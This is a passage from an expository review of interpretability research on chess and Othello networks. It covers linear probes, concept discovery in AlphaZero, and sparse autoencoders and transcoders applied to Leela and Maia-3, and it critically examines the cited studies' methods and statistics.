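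Networks can compute some combinations of features with shared neurons, as the absolute-value network did when features were rare. Shi and colleagues report that computing these combinations takes more neurons per layer than storing the results does. Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons in each layer, so there is little need for features to share them.

Chess tactics involve sharp conditions too. A knight fork works only if the knight can reach the right square and both targets are in place, so by this reasoning chess networks should contain some neurons with readable rules. Unit (5,4,6) in AlphaZero's first layer, which responds to three neighbouring pieces with empty squares in front of them, looks like one. Chess would then differ from Othello only in degree. A chess network has to combine many more such conditions with graded judgements about mobility or king safety, and it may not have enough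 neurons to represent each condition separately.

This explanation fits the evidence, but the networks differ in too many ways for the comparison to test it. Othello-GPT learned from random games, the Sudoku transformer copied a solver program, and Leela learned to play well. A better test would be to train Othello-GPT again with only 200 neurons in each MLP, about a fifth of the number of legal-move patterns. If scarcity makes neurons polysemantic, single neurons should start to respond to patterns for unrelated moves.

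## Concepts as directions across many neurons

A layer may represent a concept that no single neuron in it tracks. A linear probe tests for the concept in a weighted combination of all the layer's neurons.

### Fitting a probe to AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint (a copy of the network saved partway through training). For a graded concept, such as mobility, the probe is a weighted sum:

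g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of the layer's 16,384 activations, w holds one probe weight for each, and b is an offset. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe passes the sum through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. AlphaZero's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

Training the probe means choosing w and b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

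where cₙ is the concept's value in position n and N is the number of positions. The term ‖w‖₁, known as the L1 norm, adds up the sizes of the probe weights and ignores their signs. Cutting a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers this penalty by as much as cutting one from 1.01 to 1, so many weights end up at exactly zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. Probes for graded concepts were trained on 100,000 positions and tested on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, half of the positions had the concept, so that a probe for a rare concept could not be right nearly every time by always predicting "no".

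Stockfish 8's evaluation supplied 93 of the concepts, including versions of the same score for each side and each phase of the game. McGrath and colleagues programmed another 116, mostly narrower ones such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

They scored graded concepts with r², the measure Wen used for decision trees. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

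A probe can combine so many activations that it might do well without relying on anything AlphaZero had learned. McGrath and colleagues therefore made three comparisons. They trained probes on the raw input to check whether a concept was already easy to recover before the network processed it. They also trained probes on the activations of a network with random weights, because even that network turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, which gives a probe more numbers to combine. Finally, they replaced the concept with random numbers, and they report that those probes scored zero at every layer and checkpoint.

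### Which concepts the probes recovered

| Concept | Result in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Whether the player can capture the opponent's queen | High accuracy, reached over the early layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Accuracy rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish 8's threats score | Peaks in an early layer, then drops sharply |
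| Stockfish 8's imbalance score | Peaks in an early layer, then drops sharply |
| Number of a player's pawns on the same colour as their only bishop | Low even at its peak |
| Number of pieces a player has | High everywhere, including the raw input |

Probe results need to be compared with results from the raw input. The piece count, for example, is a plain sum of input numbers, so an accurate probe for it in layer 12 is no evidence that AlphaZero learned anything about it. The total score provides better evidence of learning, because probes recovered it poorly until about 16,000 training steps and r² passed 0.75 by 64,000.

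Detecting a mate threat requires some looking ahead. McGrath and colleagues define the concept as true when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. The network's input doesn't list the opponent's possible moves, so the network must compute something about them for a probe to recover the concept.

The imbalance score compares the two sides' pieces by type and rewards, for example, two bishops over a bishop and a knight. A weighted sum of activations recovers this score less accurately in later layers, which could mean that the network uses the information and then discards it, or that it keeps the information in a form no weighted sum can recover. To see which concepts matched AlphaZero's evaluations, McGrath and colleagues fitted the formula tanh(w · c + b) to the output of the value head, where c is now a list of six Stockfish scores. In the trained network,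 imbalance had a weight of about zero. This is consistent with imbalance having no direct role in the final evaluation, but earlier layers may still use it.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a layer 10 probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's total score. In 12 of them, the prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish 8's evaluation formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play the capture out. Taking the capture into account is more useful for AlphaZero's network, so the gap may reflect a real difference in how the two programs evaluate the position rather than an error in the probe.

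A second training run from different random weights produced very similar results for the same concepts. Separately trained networks can still rank different moves first, even when the same concepts can be recovered from them. After the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, two of four networks gave more than 85% of their probability to a pawn move, 3…a6, and the other two gave about 90% to a knight move, 3…Nf6.

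### How many units the probes needed

McGrath and colleagues write that accurate predictions needed only a small fraction of the neurons in each layer, but don't give a count. They take this as a sign that channels specialise in distinct functions that partly match human concepts.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because the L1 penalty pushes every probe towards using few units. Suppose ten units carry identical copies of a signal. A probe with a weight of 1 on one of them makes the same predictions and has the same penalty as a probe with a weight of 0.1 on each of the ten. A probe could therefore use one unit or all ten, so the number it uses doesn't show how many carry the information.

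The penalty also lowers the score of a concept that the network spreads across many units. Suppose a concept is an exact weighted sum of independent units that contribute equally, and the concept and each unit have a variance of 1. The L1 penalty then reduces each probe weight by λ/2.

| Units that carry the concept | Correct weight for each | r² with λ = 0.003 | r² with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
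| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

McGrath and colleagues tried both values of λ, among others, for graded concepts. In every row the layer contains the concept exactly, so a probe with no penalty and enough data would score 1. A drop to 0.59 would wrongly suggest that the layer contains only part of the concept.

McGrath and colleagues describe a similar problem with concepts tied to a location on the board. For example, a channel might be active at the square of any queen the player can capture. Queens are captured more often on some squares than others, so a sparse probe may keep weights for the common squares and drop the rest. They suggest that this spread across squares may partly explain the low scores for threats, since probes did well on narrower concepts such as capturing the queen. Concepts about pawns, which had many of the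 lowest scores, may also be affected, because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

### Mine and yours in Othello

A probe can also fail because it tests for a concept defined differently from the way the network represents it. In the 2022 paper *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT, which receives only a list of moves, represents the board. They trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer did much better, which suggested that the network represented the board but not as directions.

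In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead used linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and accuracy rose above 99%.

The two questions are equivalent for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but very different for a weighted sum. Let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is.

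| To move | Disc | m | t | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The product m × t gives the colour in every case, but no weighted sum pm + qt + b can separate black from white. The sum's values for the two black discs add up to 2b, and so do its values for the two white discs. To separate the colours, the sum would have to be positive for both black discs and negative for both white ones, so 2b would have to be positive and negative at once, which is impossible.

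Representing the board as mine and yours is useful to Othello-GPT because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players, so the network needs only one version of it. AlphaZero's input already shows the board from the point of view of the player to move, and McGrath and colleagues defined their concepts the same way, so their probes did not have this mismatch in point of view. But some of their failed probes may have failed for a similar reason, and a slightly different concept might have worked.

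### Recoverable and used

McGrath and colleagues use an image with scrambled or encrypted pixels to illustrate the limits of probing. The image holds the same information as the original, because anyone with the key can restore it, but it is much harder to understand.

Whether information is accessible depends on who, or what kind of probe, is reading it. If someone shuffled the 64 squares of a chessboard the same way every time, a chess player would struggle to read the position. A linear probe trained on the shuffled boards would score exactly as before, because it has a separate weight for each input and doesn't use the inputs' locations. Good encryption would prevent both the player and the probe from reading the position.

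The network computes every activation from the input, so no layer can add information about the position. A score that rises across layers means that the layers have made the information easier to recover with a weighted sum. Every concept is a function of the position, so a powerful enough probe could recover all of them from the raw board. McGrath and colleagues therefore chose linear probes, which can do less of the computation themselves.

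Recovering a concept with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson tested how far a probe's accuracy can be trusted, using a linear probe, a small neural network and a set of decision trees.

Pálsson and Björnsson's first test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. This one compressed 768 numbers describing a chessboard into 32. If the rebuilt board has the white queen on the right square, the 32 numbers must contain that information, so if a probe can't find it, the problem is with the probe. They followed two concepts as the autoencoder trained. One was whether White has a queen, which depends on 64 inputs, and the other was whether White's queen is on d1, which depends on one.

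The second test measured how much concepts matter to Stockfish's neural network. For each concept, the researchers removed every position where it held from the training data and trained a new network. They then used games between the resulting programs to measure how much strength the programs lost without those positions. They tested concepts that chess players consider important, such as being the only side with the bishop pair, and one they had invented to be useless, which was having exactly five pawns on dark squares.

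Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a linear probe's accuracy is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance. They recommend using more complex probes and also probing networks that never encountered the concept in training. If a probe recovers the concept almost as well from such a network as from the ordinary one, its accuracy is only weak evidence that the ordinary network learned to use the concept.

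Their advice on complex probes is in tension with that of McGrath and colleagues, though both have merit. A linear probe can miss a concept that the network represents, as the black-and-white probes did in Othello, while a complex probe can compute a concept that the network never did. Playing strength is also an imperfect measure of a concept's importance. Removing all training positions where one side has the only bishop pair also removes many examples that teach the network about pawns and kings, so the weaker play that follows may have several causes.

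Changing the activations tests more directly whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations until their probe indicated that a disc had changed colour. The network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so memorised training games can't fully explain the result.

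Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got the same kind of result with simple arithmetic on the mine-and-yours directions. Suppose a direction d has length 1 and the activations have a value of 3 along it, which stands for "mine". Subtracting 6d changes the value to −3, for "yours", and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. Changes like this alter the network's predictions. That is good evidence that later layers use these directions, which accuracy scores could not have established.

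The equivalent experiment is harder to design in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing the king to check. Nobody can make that queen safe from capture without changing something else about the position. Editing the network's activations avoids this problem, but it may produce a combination that never occurs in play, and the network's output might then be nonsense.

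### Unfamiliar starting positions

A direction that tracks a concept in ordinary chess games may not track it in other kinds of games. Researchers can test this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start of the game so that players can't rely on memorised openings.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applied this test to a transformer with 270 million weights that had learned from labelled positions instead of self-play. In ordinary chess, its early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy in deeper layers was only 50% to 65%. On 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled for six concepts, recognition fell by 10% to 20%.

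The study attributes the fall to memorised patterns in the model, but the probes may also have contributed. A probe trained on ordinary games could rely partly on units that track typical openings, because castled kings and developed knights tend to accompany certain concepts in those games. In Chess960, those units would make the probe less accurate even if the network represented the concept equally well. The results for single concepts are also imprecise, since each concept had an average of only 40 positions. At an accuracy of 70%, a sample of that size gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

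### Directions without names

Probes can find only concepts that someone has defined. McGrath and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which doesn't need predefined concepts. It approximates the 256 channel values at each square as a weighted sum of 36 patterns, with no negative weights. One pattern in layer 3 seemed to count the opponent's pieces that could move to a square, but most patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

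In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They used its search as well as its network. They reasoned that when AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another, some concept may be present throughout the chosen line and weaker or absent in the other.

For each pair of lines, they looked for a direction v that solves this problem:

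minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line and the rejected one. If the plan's purpose is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. (As it stands, a direction made entirely of zeros would satisfy these conditions, so the calculation must also require some minimum gap or similar.)

Suppose a layer has two units and each line has two steps. The chosen line has activations (3, 1) and (2, 4), and the rejected line has (1, 1) and (2, 2). The chosen line is higher only in the first unit at step one and only in the second unit at step two. If a direction's dot product with the activations must be at least 1 higher for the chosen line at both steps, the solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0.5, 0.5), which uses both units. In practice, Schut and colleagues compared the chosen line with several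 rejected ones that branched off at different points, hoping to make it less likely that a direction mixed unrelated concepts.

Schut and colleagues first checked the method on concepts with known labels. In layer 19, the directions put new positions in the right order 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes from a set of test puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. As few as ten examples were often enough for the piece concepts. When they strengthened the strategic directions in AlphaZero's activations, it solved more puzzles on the matching theme. Directions that had been more accurate on new positions helped more. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses these concepts as well as representing them, at least for themes that already have names.

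The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), explains how they chose where to look for concepts. They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmaster games. In layer 19, the positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and those from grandmaster games along 7,857, although the grandmaster positions were very slightly more varied before the network processed them. They focused on layer 19 and one layer in the policy head, and on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves.

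Some of the directions the researchers found, perhaps many, represented concepts that were familiar or useful in only one position, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student network was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

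Students that trained on a concept's positions improved more on that concept's positions than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random positions, so the selected positions must have been more instructive in general. Learning the concept therefore can't explain all of their advantage on its positions.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept it only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was more accurate no matter how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, which would leave 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. Because the filter compares how AlphaZero's network responds to two sets of games, a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to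 use could pass it.

### Teaching the directions to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn some of these concepts. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, since the concepts had no names. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

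| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.32. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

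The larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The student networks were compared with others that trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before the second round. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero in general, but think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. The new puzzles could also have been easier by chance. The grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero more often, but it is uncertain how much of that was due to the particular directions.

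One puzzle shows what such a concept can look like. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. In one of the main lines, White could then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.

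In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare to push a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical weaknesses to improve the placement of one's pieces and restrict the opponent's, but they concede that what the examples share isn't obvious.

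## Separating mixed features with sparse dictionaries

Schut and colleagues found unnamed directions in AlphaZero by comparing good lines of play with bad ones. The matrix factorisation that McGrath and colleagues tried needs only the activations. With the channel values for many positions in a table Z, one row per square, it looks for two smaller tables:

minimise ‖Z − ΩF‖², with no negative numbers in Ω or F

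F contains the 36 patterns, and Ω contains the amount of each pattern on each square. Suppose there are only three channels and two patterns, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1). A square with activations (3, 4, 1) then has twice the first pattern plus the second.

The patterns can't cancel one another because nothing in the sum is negative. This suits AlphaZero, whose ReLUs remove all negative activations. McGrath and colleagues factorised each of the 20 layers, which gave 720 patterns in total.

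Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained, perhaps partly because each layer had only 36. That is too few to separate hundreds of features, so the patterns would have to blend some and leave out others. If a layer has more features than its 256 channels, as the theory of superposition suggests, separating them takes a dictionary with more than 256 entries.

### Dictionaries larger than the layer

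A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives its simplest form:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Here h is the list of the layer's activations, f records how active each dictionary entry is, and ĥ is the rebuilt list of activations. Each entry has its own direction, a column of W_d, which the autoencoder adds in proportion to the entry's activity. Training minimises the average of

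‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second, the same L1 penalty that McGrath and colleagues used for their probes, keeps most entries at zero. Without it, a dictionary with more entries than units could rebuild the activations in infinitely many ways, and nothing would make its entries match the network's features.

The penalty doesn't guarantee a match, though. In the earlier example, three features share two units and have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An autoencoder with one entry for each direction rebuilds the activations exactly when only one feature is active. When the first two features are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the first two entries each have a value of 0.5 instead of 1, so the rebuilt activations are half as large as they should be.

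A fourth entry along (0.5, 0.87) solves this problem. If every entry computes ReLU(2r − 1), where r is its reading, a single feature activates only its own entry, and the pair activates only the fourth. The autoencoder rebuilds each of these cases exactly with one active entry. But the first feature's entry is inactive whenever the second feature is present.

A chess network might have one feature for "an opposing rook attacks this square" and another for "this square is next to my king". If a narrow dictionary entry represented the two together, the general entry for rook attacks might still respond only to rook attacks, but it would miss those next to the king, which matter most. Researchers call this absorption, because the narrow entry has taken over some of the general entry's cases. They call it splitting when several narrow entries replace the general one altogether.

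Many newer dictionaries drop the penalty and instead keep only the K most active entries for each input, an operation called Top-K.

A transcoder has much the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of an MLP from the MLP's input:

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the input, z is the activity of the entries and ŷ is the predicted output. An autoencoder's entry describes something present in a layer, while a transcoder's entry also specifies which inputs activate it, so it is a hypothesis about one step of the MLP's computation.

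### Testing dictionaries against the board

To check whether a dictionary has found the right features, researchers need to know some of them in advance. Board games make this possible, because a network that receives only a list of moves has good reason to keep track of the pieces. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Chess-GPT and tested them on facts such as "a white knight is on f3". (Robert Huben tried a similar test on Othello-GPT in the same year and reported that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features.)

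Karvonen and colleagues calculated two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they found the single entry with the highest F1 for each fact, then averaged these F1 scores over all the facts. F1 combines precision and recall, and other researchers had used it for Othello-GPT's neurons. For board reconstruction, they kept only entries with a precision of at least 95% for some fact. They predicted a piece on a square whenever an entry for that piece and square was active, then calculated the F1 of the predicted boards in new games.

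| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best sparse autoencoders | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sparse autoencoders on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Splitting could explain why reconstruction is so much higher than coverage. Suppose ten entries each respond to a white knight on f3 in a different tenth of the cases and are never active otherwise. Each has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, so the F1, and therefore the coverage for this fact, is only 0.18. But one of the ten is always active when the knight is there, so the reconstruction is perfect.

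Unlike the autoencoders, the probes were trained on labelled boards. The probes' high scores mean that nearly all the information about the pieces was present as directions, so the autoencoders missed or split some features that a weighted sum could recover easily.

The scores for the untrained network are good evidence that the autoencoders depend on something Chess-GPT learned. But Shi and colleagues report that on several other common tests, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones. These tests measure, for example, how well a verbal description predicts an entry's activity and how the output changes when researchers edit the activations along the entry's direction.

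Plans are harder to check than pieces. Poupart trained autoencoders on pairs of positions from a convolutional Leela network, one reached by a good line of play and the other by a worse one from the same starting position. The dictionary had a part c for what the lines shared and a part d for what distinguished them. An extra penalty encouraged the division:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the good and bad lines, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The penalty is zero if the c entries are the same for both lines and no d entry is active in both.

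Poupart shows hand-picked entries that seem to represent piece safety and rook threats, but the division into c and d entries hardly worked. A linear probe distinguished good lines from bad with an F1 of 0.566 using the d entries and 0.537 using the c entries, which should have been useless for this. Of the c entries, 153 were active in less than 0.1% of cases, and some others had become lookup tables for particular lines.

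### Rebuilding Leela from sparse parts

Lin and colleagues applied sparse dictionaries to every MLP and attention module of Leela BT4. Transcoders imitate the MLPs. For attention they used Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention, in which each entry carries a single number between squares. The activity of an entry on square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the list of numbers for square j, w · xⱼ is the entry's reading there, and Aᵢⱼ is the proportion of attention that square i gives to square j. If h7 gives 80% of its attention to d3, where the reading is 5, and the reading is 0 everywhere else, the entry's activity on h7 is 4. The terms of the sum show which squares the entry draws on, which no transcoder entry can show, because an MLP works on each square separately.

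Each of the 30 modules has 16,384 entries, nearly half a million in total, and only 30 entries per module are active on any one square. Lin and colleagues trained the modules on 800 million squares, or 12.5 million positions, from human games on Lichess. Leela learned from self-play, so the dictionaries may lack entries for patterns that rarely occur in human games.

Three chess players had found these entries much more consistent than Leela's neurons. To test the entries' meanings more directly, Lin and colleagues selected a group of them, wrote a rule for each, and counted how often each entry matched its rule. The table shows some of the results, with layers numbered from 0.

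| Layer | Rule for where the entry is active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | Opposing pieces that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 8 | Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| 0 | Squares an opposing rook defends along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| 7 | Squares of the same colour as the king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| 1 | Squares where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
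| 13 | Squares where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |

The perfect scores are for the easiest case, since Leela's input already marks the player's pawns. Lin and colleagues describe the layer 13 entry as marking squares for checkmate, but their rule tests only for check.

They attribute the low recall of some entries mainly to splitting or absorption. On this view, Leela makes finer distinctions than their rules do. The entry for the king's square colour is active only on squares of the right colour, but on fewer than a tenth of them, so its activity must also depend on something the label leaves out. If splitting is the explanation, other entries should cover the missing squares. Researchers could check this by finding those entries and measuring the recall of the whole group.

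The recall figures may also be too high. Lin and colleagues calculated them from up to 1,000 activations of each entry. If they sampled only positions where the entry was active somewhere, they left out positions where it should have been active and wasn't.

Other entries have no label. Lin and colleagues report that entries active in a large share of positions are especially hard to interpret, and that language models can't yet label entries reliably, even when given the board and the active squares. The dictionaries also miss part of what Leela computes. They explain more than 60% of the variation in every module's output, with the lowest values for attention in the middle layers. The unexplained part, up to 40%, could include an important feature.

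### A mate that Leela ranked second

The main experiments by Lin and colleagues use one position in which White can checkmate immediately. White's queen captures a pawn by moving from h3 to h7, where the bishop on d3 protects it. Leela BT4 finds 99.6% of such mates in one without search, but it missed this one. It gave 35.8% of its probability to a pawn capture, fxg7+, 28.8% to the mate, Qxh7+, and 26.1% to a different queen capture, Qxd7.

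To find the entries that mattered, they changed Leela's running sum at one layer and let the rest of the network continue as usual:

h̃ = h + α · a · W

Here a is an entry's activity, W is its direction and α sets the size of the change. At α = −1, the edit removes the entry's contribution. The edit passes through Leela's own later layers, not the dictionaries' imitations of them, so the resulting change in a move's probability is evidence about Leela. For each move, the study kept the 200 entries with the largest effects and then measured how removing one changed the activity of the others.

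Three attention entries, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues masked that link in all three, the probability of the mating move fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%, dividing its odds by about 1.3. When they instead subtracted twice each entry's contribution (α = −2), the probability fell to 0.7%, dividing the original odds by about 57.

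This could happen if the function is spread across layers. The three entries have similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones), compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Suppose each of the three adds 1 along a shared direction, and entries in other layers add another 2, for a total of 5. Masking the three leaves 2, which may be enough for later layers to treat the queen as protected on h7. Subtracting twice each contribution removes 6 and leaves −1, so it also cancels what the other entries added.

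The collapse to 0.7% isn't conclusive, because −1 is lower than 0, the value expected with no bishop. An activation outside the usual range can disrupt a network for unrelated reasons. Lin and colleagues checked 100 other positions and found that the probability of the top move changed almost linearly as they varied α between −2 and 2. But they varied one entry at a time, so the check doesn't rule out a disruption when three entries change together. Masking the link in the other bishop entries as well would better test whether the function is spread across layers.

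The next experiment involved an entry that responds to squares an opposing rook defends along a rank. Black's rook on f7 defends the knight on g7, but the knight blocks it from defending the pawn on h7, so the entry is active on g7 and not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activity to h7, as though the rook defended that square too. The mate's probability fell to 9.32%, and a later entry that marks targets for the queen became inactive on h7. This is better evidence for the label than precision alone, since the change had the effect a real defender would have.

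Removing a single entry had a much larger effect in the last experiment. Taking White's own pawn on g2 off the board raised the mate's probability from 28.8% to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn there and removing only the own-pawn entry on g2 raised it to 90.6%. This entry is in layer 0, and every later layer depends on what it adds. An edit there is close to changing the input itself, whereas by layer 7 or 8 several layers may already have added information about the bishop.

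Lin and colleagues attribute the result to what they call defensive fixation. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and they think this leads Leela to give too much weight to defence and miss an immediate win. Removing the own-pawn entry reduced the activity of a queen-exchange entry by 37%, and that entry tends to be more active when the queen is protected (correlation 0.52). But steering the queen-exchange entry directly, at α = −2, raised the mate's probability by only 3.62 percentage points. The whole increase was about 62 points, so this link explains little of it.

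A simpler explanation is that the other moves look worse without the pawn. The score for fxg7+ fell from 2.26 to −0.79 and the score for Qxd7 from 1.95 to −2.24, while the score for the mate rose from 2.04 to 3.53. Changing only the first two scores would have raised the mate's probability to about 70%, and changing only the mate's score would have raised it to about 65%. A good part of the improvement therefore came from the lower scores of the other two moves, which doesn't require Leela to have become better at recognising the mate.

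### Which entries different moves use

In other positions, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential entries for each of Leela's two top-ranked moves. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of entries on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Positions | Overlap | Approximate number of shared entries |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Leela strongly prefers one move | 1.63% | 3 |
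| Leela is undecided | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | 24 |

Random sets of entries would overlap by 0.17%. Leela's two main options therefore share some entries, but most of the influential ones are specific to one move. To learn why Leela chose a move, someone could study those entries without understanding the whole network. These counts treat the same entry on two squares as two separate entries, which can make the moves look more independent than they are.

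In the deepest layers, most of the influence comes from entries on the squares where the move begins and ends. Leela's policy head contributes to this because it scores a move using only those two squares.

The method also gave a more detailed account of a puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, in which a knight sacrifice on g6 prepares a rook checkmate on h4. While Leela considers the sacrifice, entries for rook attacks are active on h4, and an attention entry in layer 14 carries information from h4 to g6. This agrees with the earlier evidence from attention heads, but it comes from a single puzzle.

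### One entry for two layers in Maia-3

If a function is spread across layers, a separate dictionary for each layer may list it several times. Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on an earlier version of Maia-3, which can reduce this repetition. Its entries for layer 3 help predict the MLP outputs of both layers 3 and 4:

ŷ₃ = D₃₃a₃ + b₃

ŷ₄ = D₃₄a₃ + D₄₄a₄ + b₄

Here a₃ and a₄ are the activities of the entries in the two layers, the tables D convert them into outputs, and b₃ and b₄ are offsets. For instance, if both MLPs add the same information about a pin, one entry in layer 3 can represent both additions.

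Monroe and colleagues chose these two layers because computing power was limited and early tests suggested they were the easiest to interpret. Each layer has 8,192 entries, many of which respond to tactical patterns such as forks and pins, most strongly on the squares involved. Some entries made no sense from the positions alone but became clear once the researchers knew which squares activated them.

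To avoid hand-picking, they annotated the first 20 entries from each layer, since the entries are in arbitrary order. This sample is fairer than the entries Poupart selected, but they labelled each entry from the positions that activated it most strongly. The entry may respond to something else when it is less active, as neurons did in the toy models of superposition. They also report no ablations of these entries, so the labels aren't evidence that Maia-3 uses the entries to choose its moves.

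The transcoder reproduces the MLP outputs with an error of 1.6%, which looks far better than the dictionaries for Leela, but it may use many more entries to do so. Monroe and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.90. If this means that 90% of the entries are inactive, about 800 are active in each layer on a typical square, compared with 30 for Leela. A description with 800 parts for one square is much harder to read than one with 30, even if each part has a clear meaning.

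### The right output by another route

A transcoder could predict an MLP's output accurately without computing it in the same way. The MLP might multiply the number of attackers by the exposure of the king, as in the earlier example. A transcoder could produce the same numbers from a lookup table with an entry for each common combination, such as "three attackers, exposure 2". Their outputs might then differ for combinations that were rare in training.

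Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this kind of failure in five families of language models. They looked for paraphrases that would change a dictionary's 20 most active entries as much as possible. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 of the 20 entries in place for the autoencoders and 18 for the transcoders, on average across layers. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 remained for the autoencoders and 14 for the transcoders. In Gemma 2, the autoencoders were more stable than the transcoders.

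They also defined how far a dictionary may depart from the network. For a transcoder, the condition is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖∞ ≤ δ for every x in a given region

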